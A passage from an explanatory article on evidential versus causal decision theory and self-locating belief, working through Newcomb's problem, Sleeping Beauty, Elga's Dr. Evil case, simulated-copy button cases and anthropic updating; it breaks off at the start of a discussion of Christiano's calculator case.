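# Evidential decision theory and incentives from correlation with simulated agents

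## Background: choosing on evidence when you may be a simulated copy

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks acts by their expected value conditional on the agent performing them. The best act is therefore the one she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. The main alternative, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by the value she can expect them to cause. The two rankings usually agree, because an act that indicates a good outcome usually does so by causing it. They differ when an act is evidence of something good that it does not help cause.

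If another person thinks very much as you do, your decision is evidence about theirs, even if neither of you can influence the other. Now suppose that some of these people are simulated copies, which run on a computer and reason as the original does. The original and the copies are all subjects, meaning individuals, real or simulated, with their own experiences and payoffs. None of them can tell whether they are the original or a copy. The original's act is then evidence about both what the others do and which subject she is, so EDT can recommend that she act as if she cared about the whole group even if she cares only about herself. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be right to do so. Their disagreement has no settled name, and it rests on older disputes about choice and about people's beliefs about their own place in the world.

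### Evidence and causes

Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the products. For EDT the sum is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o to the agent, and P(o | a) is her credence (her degree of belief) in o given that she does a. CDT keeps the utilities and changes the probabilities:

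C(a) = Σ P(a → o) × U(o)

Here a → o is the conditional "if she were to do a, o would come about". Robert Stalnaker suggested using such conditionals in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Lewis and Brian Skyrms built causal theories without the conditionals. In their approach, the agent lists the possible states of the world that she cannot influence, keeps her credences in them fixed, and considers how well each act would turn out in each state.

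In everyday cases, EDT and CDT give the same result. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who thinks she will pass an exam with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Studying means missing out on fun, so she values passing at 1 and failing at −8 if she studies, but at 5 and −2 if she doesn't. EDT gives studying an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. CDT gives the same numbers because studying raises her chances by causing her to know more.

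Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Robert Nozick published in 1969, pulls the formulas apart. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to leave the other one behind. For an agent who is 95% confident that the forecast is right, the evidential values are:

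- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin, and with these payoffs it would still favour it at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT the accuracy doesn't matter, because her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box. If her credence that it is there is p, the expected value is $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

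Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor offered one-boxers better options, just as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich by upgrading. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. Nozick found that people split almost evenly and that each half thought the other silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Opinion was still divided in 2020. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for that year, 31% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two, and most of the rest gave some other answer. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may herself be the simulation, and *When to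 take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines what a simulated chooser would want.

A psychological twin can do the predictor's job. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners choose separately whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose each cares only about her own sentence and is 80% confident that the other, who thinks much as she does, will choose as she does. Counting years in prison as negative utility, the evidential values are:

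- Stay silent: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4
- Confess: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

EDT favours silence, as it does for any degree of matching above two thirds. CDT favours confessing, because confessing shortens her sentence either way, by one year if the other prisoner is silent and by three if the other confesses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, silence is auspicious but not efficacious.

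If the twins match perfectly, two evidential agents serve one year each and two causal agents serve five years each. The evidential prisoner's silence greatly benefits her twin, but she doesn't stay silent for her twin's sake. She does so because of evidence about conduct, meaning what an act indicates about how other agents act. She is certain which prisoner she is.

### Where in the world you are

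Copies add doubt about one's own position in the world. A person can have this doubt even when she knows a great deal about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only then did he come to believe that he was that shopper.

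In Lewis's more extreme example, two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which subject one is or what time it is.

Philosophers represent such beliefs formally with centred worlds. A centred world is a triple (w, i, t) of a possible world, an individual in it and a time. If a world contains an original and one copy at some moment, it yields two centred worlds for that moment, one centred on each. An agent who can't tell which of the two she is divides her credence between these centred worlds.

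Elga's indifference principle, from *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. He calls two centred worlds similar if they share the same possible world and their marked individuals are, at the marked times, in states that feel exactly alike from the inside. By this principle, a woman who knows that a computer is running 999 copies indistinguishable from her should assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being the original.

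Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to think it as likely that you are a brain in a vat, in some quite different world, as that your life is roughly what it seems. Elga calls that stronger claim absurd and rejects it.

Elga's argument for the restricted principle starts with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The outcome of the toss affects nothing. The next morning, Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. On waking, Al should assign heads a probability of 10%, and he should still do so if he learns that he is Al. The contested premise is that he should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga supports this by comparing a case in which the researchers use the coin to decide which of the two men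 wakes up at all. Whoever wakes can infer the same thing, but he knew beforehand that someone would wake feeling just like this, so he has learned nothing about the coin.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. After the strange news, heads has weight 0.1a and tails has weight 0.9(1 − a). By the premise, these weights are in the ratio 1 to 9, so a must be 1/2. The principle has critics, and anyone who rejects it must also reject one of these steps, most plausibly the one about the strange news.

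### Sleeping Beauty

Indifference specifies how to divide credence among the subjects within one world, but not how to weigh that world against another with more subjects, or more moments, that fit the agent's experience. The standard test case for weighing such worlds is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to wide attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

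Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands heads, that is her only awakening. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

Halfers answer 1/2. Before the experiment Beauty gave heads 1/2, and she always knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders answer 1/3, since over many runs only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Elga reaches 1/3 without relying on frequencies. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, so she should give "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" the same credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers could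 just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she should give heads 1/2 for a fair coin not yet tossed. So she should also give "heads and Monday" the same credence as "tails and Monday". The three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to one, each is 1/3.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

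Each answer has a general rule behind it. In the version that Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives, they are:

- Self-sampling assumption (halfers): keep the ordinary probability of each world, and within a world treat yourself as a random draw from the observers of your kind who exist there.
- Self-indication assumption (thirders): treat yourself as a random draw from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist.

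Conitzer (2015) stresses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that "halfing" and "thirding" name methods rather than fixed fractions. A thirder multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of awakenings in it that fit her evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If tails led to a hundred awakenings, she would give heads a probability of 1/101, while a halfer would still give it 1/2.

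Halfers also disagree about what Beauty should believe if she learns that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers update in the ordinary way and raise their credence in heads to 2/3, which many people find hard to accept for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. Double halfers stay at 1/2 and give up the ordinary updating rule. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority of published positions and argues against the Lewisian view by supposing that Beauty dreams lucidly on both mornings, however the coin lands. During the dream, she gives each of the four combinations of day and outcome a probability of 1/4. Being woken rules out "heads and Tuesday", so her credence in heads drops to 1/3. A Lewisian can object that Beauty doesn't dream in the original story, though the story doesn't rule it out.

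The dispute is unresolved, partly because it is hard to test credences by their results without also assuming a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer together with EDT, and describes a game that a thirder who follows EDT accepts at a guaranteed loss. Such a thirder can expect trouble more generally, because she counts the second awakening under tails twice. Her credences already favour tails because of that awakening, and it enters again through the payoffs, since under EDT accepting a bet now is evidence that she also accepts it on the other day. Armstrong observes that an evidential agent who uses the self-sampling assumption generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent who uses the self-indication assumption, so an onlooker can't infer an agent's credences or decision theory from behaviour alone.

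### "Everything to me!"

The credences and the decision rule still don't fix what an agent with copies should do. It also matters whose payoffs she values. An impartial agent values the total that all subjects receive, with no extra weight for herself. An egoist values only what she herself receives, whichever subject she turns out to be. (Selfishness is less clear than it looks once copies exist. Armstrong separates a psychological from a physical version and finds that they lead to different decisions.)

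Identical copies want the same outcome if they are impartial, but not if they are egoists. Suppose two egoist copies wake in identical rooms, one on the left and one on the right, and $100 will go to one of them. Both have the same thought, which Armstrong words as "everything to me!" But only money in the left room would satisfy the left copy, whether or not she knows she is on the left, and only money in the right room would satisfy her twin. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Impartial copies would have no such conflict, since the total is $100 either way.

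Centred worlds make the difference precise. An impartial agent's utilities attach to worlds, an egoist's to worlds with a subject marked in them. Leaving times aside, the evidential value of an act for an egoist is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) × P(i | w, a) × (what subject i receives in w)

where the sum runs over every world w and every subject i in w who might be her. The first probability carries evidence about conduct, along with whatever else the act indicates about the world. The second carries evidence about location, meaning what the act indicates about which subject she is. Suppose, to invent another case, that a computer runs nine copies of a woman if a predictor expects her to press a button, and none otherwise. If the predictor never errs, then by the indifference principle she should be 90% confident that she is a copy, given that she presses, and certain that she is the original, given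 that she doesn't. An impartial agent can ignore that shift, because the total in each world is the same whoever she is. An egoist can't, if copies and originals fare differently.

Pressing the button is evidence that an egoist is a copy, just as a prisoner's silence is evidence that her twin is silent too, but neither act causes what it is evidence for. Under EDT, both kinds of evidence still count towards an egoist's choice, and they can lead her to make sacrifices for subjects whose welfare she doesn't care about. The question is when evidence from a correlated subject gives an egoist a reason to act and when it only seems to.

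## How correlation makes one person's choice serve several: worked cases

Doubt about who you are can change what you should do even when your act isn't evidence of anything. Elga argued for the indifference principle to settle such a case. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation, where he has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never lies.

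Before the message came, Dr. Evil might have planned to ignore any such threat, because he knew he was Dr. Evil, nobody could take the station, and he didn't care what happened to duplicates. Elga argues that he can't reason this way once he has read the message. He remembers growing up as a young mastermind, but so does Dup. He can still trust those memories as a record of Dr. Evil's past, but he can't tell from them whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. By the indifference principle, his credence that he is Dup should be 1/2. Elga concludes that he should surrender, because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

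Elga's argument doesn't mention EDT or CDT, and the two agree about the case. To put illustrative numbers on it, let the launch be worth 10 to Dr. Evil and torture −100 to Dup, and let surrender be worth 0 to either man. The values are then:

- Refuse: 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−100) = −45
- Surrender: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0

Both theories use the same probabilities here. Both men exist whatever he does, so surrendering gives him no evidence about which one he is. It suggests that the other man is surrendering too, but neither man's payoff depends on what the other does. (This assumes that the PDF's laboratory isn't on Earth, where the bomb could harm Dup. Elga doesn't say where it is.) If he is Dup, surrendering prevents his torture, so CDT counts that in its favour. His doubt about his location is enough to create the incentive, even if his act gives him no evidence about where he is or what the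 other man does.

Dr. Evil doesn't need a credence of exactly 1/2, either. With these payoffs, he should surrender if his credence in being Dup is above 1/11. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the indifference principle. He argues that such principles usually treat uncertainty, where a person has no odds to go on, as if it were risk, where he has them, and that they tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases. Dr. Evil could accept this and still surrender, provided his credence in being Dup is above 1/11. If he should have no definite credence, he can't do the calculation.

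Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. He could have filled the battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state matching his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. With the numbers above, one such brain is enough to make him refuse. Averaged over the three subjects, refusing gives (10 − 100 + 0)/3 = −30 and surrendering gives (0 + 0 − 100)/3 ≈ −33. If the PDF then adds a second duplicate, he surrenders again. Elga calls this a "brain race" and dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on it. But every step of the race is also rational under CDT, so it is no objection to EDT in particular.

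### The button

Dr. Evil would build the brains in vats while he still knew that he was Dr. Evil. In the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, by contrast, the person deciding whether to create copies can't tell whether she is already one of them.

A woman faces a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer runs 1,000 copies of her, and each copy faces what looks like the same choice, though a copy's buttons don't start any further simulations. The original receives $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for "not sim". A copy receives $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". Each wants only the money that she herself will hold at the end, and all of them choose alike. (The post first gave the payoffs as utilities of 1 and 0.9 for the original and 0.2 and 0.1 for a copy. Its author switched to money because identical agents with separate utility functions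 could look like a contradiction.)

If she presses "sim", there are N copies and one original, and she can't tell which of them she is. If she presses "not sim", then so does the original, so there are no copies and she must be the original. For an egoist who follows EDT, the values are:

- Sim: (1/(N + 1)) × 10 + (N/(N + 1)) × 2 = (10 + 2N)/(N + 1)
- Not sim: 9

With 1,000 copies "sim" is worth about $2.01. Even a single copy brings it down to $6, so she presses "not sim".

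Yet "sim" pays $1 more whether she is the original or a simulation. If p is her credence that she is the original, then under CDT the expected value of "sim" is 10p + 2(1 − p) dollars and that of "not sim" is 9p + 1(1 − p) dollars, a difference of $1 for every p. Some readers of the post thought this settled the matter until others pointed out that the same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

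One commenter said that preferring "not sim" felt like falling for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Originals and copies each do better by pressing "sim", but nearly everyone who presses it is a copy, and copies earn little. The comparison is good but not exact, because no copy ever presses "not sim". A copy exists only if the original pressed "sim", and she presses the same button. The dominance argument therefore compares the copy's $2 with a $1 payment that nobody ever receives. To a defender of EDT, that payment isn't a real possibility. A causal decision theorist replies that it is what a copy would get if she pressed the other button, even if no copy ever does.

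Another worry in the comments was that the reasoning is circular, because what she should press depends on whether she is simulated, which in turn depends on what she presses. She can avoid the circularity by evaluating each act separately, as EDT always does. She supposes that she presses "sim", works out how likely she is to be a copy in that case, and values the act accordingly. She then does the same for "not sim" and compares the two results.

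CDT has more trouble in a variant that two commenters suggested, in which copies earn $1 for pressing "sim" and $2 for "not sim". The causal advantage of "sim" is then 2p − 1, where p is the probability that she is the original, so she should press it only if she is probably the original. But if she expects to press "sim", she is almost certainly a copy and should press "not sim". If she expects to press "not sim", she is the original and should press "sim". Neither plan is stable, and one of the commenters thought she would have to use a mixed strategy, choosing at random. EDT still recommends "not sim", at $9 against about $1.01 for "sim".

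In the button case, her payoff never depends directly on what anyone else presses. Correlation matters only because her choice is evidence about where she is. If she refuses, that is evidence that the original also refused, and so that there are no copies she could be. The post's author asks whether, if the computer ran the simulation a year later, she could "choose" which year it is. Under EDT, pressing "not sim" would be good evidence that it is still the earlier year.

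An impartial agent would press "sim" because the total payoff is $2,010 with the copies and $9 without them. The egoist's refusal costs the original a dollar and benefits nobody.

### A one-way transfer

Dr. Evil and the woman at the button each act on evidence about their own prospects, and neither gives anything up for someone else's benefit. EDT can lead an egoist to do so, as a made-up case shows. There is one real subject and one simulated copy, and neither can tell which she is. Each can pay 1. If the simulated subject pays, the real subject receives 10, but the real subject's own payment benefits no one.

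Suppose that the two always choose alike. If both pay, the real subject ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 and the simulated subject with −1. If neither pays, both end up with 0. For an egoist who thinks each location equally likely, the evidential values are:

- Pay: 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × (−1) = 4
- Refuse: 0

So both pay, whereas under CDT both would refuse. Paying costs a subject 1 whether she is real or simulated. If she is real, paying doesn't affect whether the other subject pays, and if she is simulated, the benefit it causes goes to someone else. Whatever her credence that the other subject pays, she is better off by 1 if she keeps her money.

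A subject's paying is evidence about what the other subject does. If she is the real one, her paying indicates that the simulated one is paying too, which is worth 10 to her. It isn't evidence about which one she is, because both subjects exist whether or not she pays, so her credence that she is real stays at 1/2. Her reason to pay also depends on this uncertainty. A subject who knew that she was simulated would gain nothing by paying, whatever the other did, so she would refuse, and a real subject who knew this would refuse too.

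The simulated subject loses 1 for certain and never receives the gain. She accepts the loss because she thinks she might be the real subject, who does receive it. She gives no weight to the real subject's gain if that subject is someone else, so she isn't being generous.

If both subjects cared only about the real one's money, CDT would also recommend paying. Paying would cause a gain of 10 if she were simulated and a loss of 1 if she were real, for an expected gain of 4.5. The essay *Can you control the past?* makes the same point about Newcomb's problem. Some people hope to make CDT recommend one box by supposing that the predictor works by simulating the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2, expects both versions of herself to take one box with 99% probability, and cares only about what the real one receives. Under CDT,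 the expected value is then $995,005 for taking one box and $495,505 for taking both. But if each version cares only about herself, and the predictor shuts the simulation down right after its choice, the simulated one gains nothing from either choice, so CDT recommends both boxes again. EDT still recommends one box to an egoist, because taking it is evidence that, if she is real, the million is there.

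### The average over everyone she might be

The transfer is an instance of a general result. Suppose that N subjects exist whatever the agent does, that she has equal credence in being each of them, and that all of them do whatever she does. Write uᵢ(a) for what subject i receives when everyone does a. The egoist's evidential value is then

V(a) = Σ P(i | a) × uᵢ(a) = (1/N) × Σ uᵢ(a)

This is the average of the N payoffs. An impartial agent values their sum. If N is fixed, dividing the sum by N doesn't change which act ranks highest, so an egoist who follows EDT makes the same choices as an impartial agent.

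A correlated egoist will accept very lopsided outcomes. Suppose that 1,000 correlated egoists can choose an act that gives 999 of them 2 each and takes 1,000 from the remaining one. The total is 998, an average gain of just under 1, so all of them choose it, including the one who loses 1,000.

Armstrong reaches a related result without using self-locating credences. He offers Sleeping Beauty, at each awakening, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks what she should pay for it. A total utilitarian will pay up to £2/3, because she counts the gain after tails twice, once for each awakened Beauty who receives it. An average utilitarian will pay up to £1/2. An agent Armstrong calls psychologically selfish values whichever copy exists if the coin landed heads, but only herself if it landed tails. If the coupon costs x, her utility is −x after heads and 1 − x after tails, the same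 as the average utilitarian's, so Armstrong concludes that she should pay the same price. A physically selfish agent, who gives no value to a heads world in which she isn't the one who exists, will pay up to £2/3. Both results for selfish agents rely on the principle that problems with the same possible combinations of choices and the same utilities should be decided the same way. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that this principle seems to assume EDT.

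In Armstrong's case, the coin determines how many subjects there are, so the egoist's answer under EDT depends on how she weighs worlds of different sizes. At a price of £x, a halfer's expected gain is £(1/2 − x), so she pays up to £1/2. A thirder's is £(2/3 − x), so she pays up to £2/3. They disagree because a halfer averages within each world and then across worlds, while a thirder pools all the possible awakenings before averaging.

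The formula also fits the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Can you control the past?*, two identical deterministic AI systems, each of which wants money only for itself, must choose between sending the other $1,000,000 and taking $1,000. If both send, each gets $1,000,000, which is also the average. Neither system needs to be uncertain about which one it is. If one has a blue hat and the other a red hat, EDT still recommends sending as long as the hats don't disturb the correlation, because sending is evidence that the other system sends too. In the one-way transfer, by contrast, the real subject gains at the simulated subject's expense, and the simulated subject accepts this only because she doesn't know which one she is.

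| Case | What EDT recommends to an egoist | What CDT recommends | What EDT recommends if each subject knows who she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil | Surrender | Surrender | Dr. Evil launches, Dup surrenders |
| Button | Press "not sim" | Press "sim" | All press "sim" |
| One-way transfer | Pay | Refuse | Both refuse |
| Twin dilemma | Send the million | Take the thousand | Both send the million, if they still choose alike |

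### What the averaging result needs

Equal credence is the easiest premise to give up. If an agent rejects the indifference principle and holds unequal credences, she weights the payoffs by those credences, and the incentive often remains. In the transfer, if her credence that she is real is p, paying is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, so she pays whenever p is above 1/10.

The number of subjects must also stay fixed for the egoist to choose as an impartial agent would. In the button case, the egoist still maximises an average, but pressing "sim" adds a thousand poorly paid subjects, which lowers the average while raising the total.

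Averaging also requires payoffs that one agent can measure on a single scale. A commenter on the button case supposed that the original wants paperclips and the copies want to save lives, and asked how anyone unsure which she was could compare ten paperclips with two million lives. Identical egoists who all want money avoid that problem, but another commenter thought their goals were still defective. On this view, someone who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine should first rewrite the goal to name a particular person, because otherwise the copy will want the throne for itself. Someone replied that he might step out of the machine as the copy, and would then have given away his own prospects. Another participant accepted that an egoist can do the calculation and doubted only whether the answer means anything.

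The derivation also assumes that the subjects she might be are the same subjects whose acts are correlated with hers. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) distinguishes these two sets and allows for an agent whom others simulate several times with different observations. The red-hatted twin belongs only to the second set. His choice is correlated with the blue-hatted twin's, but the blue-hatted twin knows he isn't the one in red, so he considers what the red-hatted twin does but not what the red-hatted twin receives. How widely the second set extends is open to dispute. The argument in Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) requires that an act can be evidence of what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information, as well as with identical information. A Dutch book is a set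 of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

### Imperfect correlation

In practice, copies might differ slightly or receive slightly different inputs. Let m be the probability that the other subject does what the agent does. In the transfer, paying is then worth 5m − 1 and refusing 5(1 − m), because even an agent who refuses may be real and receive 10 from a simulated subject who pays. She pays if m is above 0.6. At m = 0.5 her act is no evidence about what the other subject does, and refusing is better by 1, as it is under CDT. The twins need less correlation because a million is at stake against a thousand. Sending is better if m is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

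*Can you control the past?* argues that the twins' choices would probably stay strongly correlated despite small copying errors, differently coloured hats or some randomness in their surroundings. A light that tells only one twin that the other has already chosen may weaken the correlation more, since some people who see it start to think that the matter is closed and they might as well take the thousand. The essay also concedes that its case feels weaker if the twins match only when they reason carefully about real money and would choose differently if they were playing around. It still recommends cooperating, because the correlation that matters is the one under the real incentives.

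The button case is much more fragile, at least for a thirder. Suppose that before deciding, the woman gives a credence of 1/2 to the original's pressing "sim", and that if the original does, each of the 1,000 copies independently has a 99% chance of pressing it too. About ten copies will then press "not sim". A thirder weighs those ten against the one original who would press "not sim" in the world without copies, so if she presses it, her credence that she is the original is only 1/11. The values become:

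- Sim: (10 + 990 × 2)/991 ≈ 2.01
- Not sim: (9 + 10 × 1)/11 ≈ 1.73

She now presses "sim". A halfer doesn't give a world extra weight for containing more subjects, so if she presses "not sim" she is still 99% confident that she is the original. She values "not sim" at about $8.92 and still presses it. With perfect copies the two agreed, because each choice fixed the number of subjects. If one copy in a hundred acts differently from the original, the decision depends on how she answers the Sleeping Beauty problem.

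### The charge that an incentive is spurious

Under EDT, the simulated subject has an incentive to pay. Calling that incentive spurious means claiming that it gives her no real reason to act, even though her evidence is sound and her calculations are correct. People who accept all the figures above can still disagree about this claim, because it concerns what makes something a reason.

Lewis made the classic form of the charge against EDT when he wrote that the noncausal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow contrasts CDT's aim of improving the world with EDT's aim of giving yourself good news about it.

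One commenter on the button case argued that pressing "sim" lowers what the woman can expect only by changing what she knows, without making her worse off, so she should press it. The commenter compared this to erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making one less likely. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who had lost the evidence would feel safer than they were, whereas the woman isn't misled whichever button she presses. If she presses "sim", she expects about $2, and nearly everyone who presses it does get $2. If she presses "not sim", she concludes that she is the original, and if the copies are perfect, she is right. She also differs from a man in *Can you control the past?* who fears that his candidate has lost and scribbles a victory headline over the newspaper. If he is rational,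 he is exactly as worried as before, whereas pressing "not sim" gives her good evidence that she is the original. The causal objection has to be that pressing the button didn't make her the original, and that objection applies equally to someone who takes one box.

EDT can also make ignorance valuable. In the button case, if all the subjects learned who they were before choosing, they would all press "sim". A woman who doesn't yet know therefore expects about $2.01 if she is going to find out and $9 if she isn't, so she would pay up to $6.99 not to be told. In Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University*, a professor who calls herself an evidential altruist does something similar. She wants to give a visitor one painful shock. Last week, a reliable machine gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that the professor would hold back today, and none if it predicted that she would give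 the shock. The visitor remembers what happened and offers to tell her. The professor puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew, she would have no reason to give the shock.

Her behaviour looks absurd, but so does that of the play's other professor, who follows CDT. He keeps sticking his finger into outlets that shock almost exactly the people they predict will touch them, because touching an outlet is better for him whatever it has predicted. Elga holds that the two situations have the same structure, so intuition must be misleading people about at least one of them. He concludes that defenders of either theory must also explain away the intuitions against it. The simulated subject's certain loss may look just as absurd, but on Elga's view that alone wouldn't show that her incentive is spurious.

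Lewis's complaint doesn't apply equally to every case. It doesn't apply to Dr. Evil's surrender, because CDT also recommends surrendering, so a critic has to dispute his credence instead. In the button case, the complaint is about the use of evidence about location. The transfer and the twin dilemma both rely on evidence about conduct, so anyone who thinks that the twins should cooperate but that the simulated subject shouldn't pay has to find another difference between the cases. The obvious candidate is that both twins gain from cooperating, while the simulated subject always loses by paying.

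## The view that these incentives are real reasons

An evidentialist can answer that no other difference is needed. The simulated subject's loss would count against paying only if she knew she was simulated. She doesn't know this, and she is following her evidence, as the twin is.

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends a general policy of following the evidence that is not specific to egoists. The policy combines EDT with anthropic updating, which means shifting credence towards worlds where observations like one's own are more common. In the comments, he says he is trying to choose so that he expects the best consequences conditional on his choice. He also likes that EDT ignores impossible outcomes.

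His argument for updating doesn't involve bets at all. He asks how likely an agent would be to observe x if the world were w, and splits the answer into two factors:

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × n(x, w) / n(w)

Here n(w) is the number of observers in w, and n(x, w) is the number who observe x. The fraction n(x, w)/n(w) assumes that, if she exists in w, she is equally likely to be any of its observers. If she was certain to exist in any suitable world, P(I exist | w) is 1 and only the fraction matters. If a world with more observers was proportionally more likely to include her, n(w) cancels and leaves n(x, w). If each of Sleeping Beauty's awakenings counts as an observer, the fraction gives the halfer's answer and n(x, w) gives the thirder's.

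One commenter complained that DiGiovanni simply assumes the equal chances. DiGiovanni grants some merit to a rival view, on which each person was always going to be the observer she is, so her evidence rules out only worlds where nobody has it. But he thinks anyone who prefers this view should defend it as a view about evidence, rather than reject updating because of how updaters bet.

### Bets that lose either way

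The bets in question go back to Briggs (2010), and DiGiovanni restates them with small adjustable amounts. With those amounts set at $1, scientists offer Sleeping Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. At each awakening they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she is a thirder who follows EDT and wants as much money as possible over the whole experiment, she values the bets as follows:

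- Sunday bet: 1/2 × 17 + 1/2 × (−14) = 1.50
- Waking bet: 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 2 × 6 ≈ 1.67

The extra factor of 2 arises because, after tails, accepting on one day means accepting on both. She takes every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands: 17 − 19 after heads, and −14 + 6 + 6 after tails.

DiGiovanni replies that it depends on whether she can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she commits to taking only the Sunday bet, because she has no waking evidence yet and can see that the bets together lose money. If she can't, she wakes up thinking tails twice as likely as heads, and the waking bet looks good to her whether or not she took the Sunday one. The arithmetic supports him. If she took the Sunday bet, then by her waking credences, refusing the waking bet has an expected value of 1/3 × 17 − 2/3 × 14 ≈ −$3.67, while accepting it guarantees a loss of only $2. Someone who thinks she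 should refuse has to dispute her credences or her decision rule, and the certainty of the loss is not by itself an objection to either.

Critics can still accuse her of inconsistency, because if she would commit on Sunday to betting as though she had never updated, it's unclear in what sense she holds the updated belief. DiGiovanni traces this complaint to a view he calls pragmatism, on which a belief is reasonable only if the agent uses it to choose and her choices then meet the standards of good decision-making. He rejects this view. EDT ranks the available acts, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable. If Beauty has bound herself, she has no decision left to make; otherwise, she uses her beliefs to decide. He also sees no reason for her to keep choosing from Sunday's point of view, which gave equal weight to a world that turned out not to exist. He admits that he can't refute someone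 who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be best from that earlier point of view, though such a person already rejects his view before hearing about any bets.

I find DiGiovanni's point about values harder to reject. The bets work only against an agent who follows EDT and also cares about the payoffs of others in her situation, or about her own payoffs on the other day. If the bets showed that she shouldn't update, what she should believe about a coin would depend on how confident she is in EDT and how generous she is. He calls this "bizarrely ad hoc".

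A different worry came up in the comments. An agent who expects her future self to update in ways she now dislikes has a motive to change herself so that she won't update that way. Over time most agents might descend from ones that had made this change, and it would be odd if almost nobody used the correct way of forming beliefs. DiGiovanni doesn't find this odd because, unlike those agents, he has no predecessors who bound him to a way of updating.

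### The calculator

Paul Christiano found a simpler case, which DiGiovanni discusses, in which an updating evidentialist bets badly. An agent has 50% credence in a mathematical statement X. She consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it outputs "true". Someone then offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. She should now be 99% confident in X, which gives the bet an expected loss of $9.01.

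Christiano makes four assumptions:
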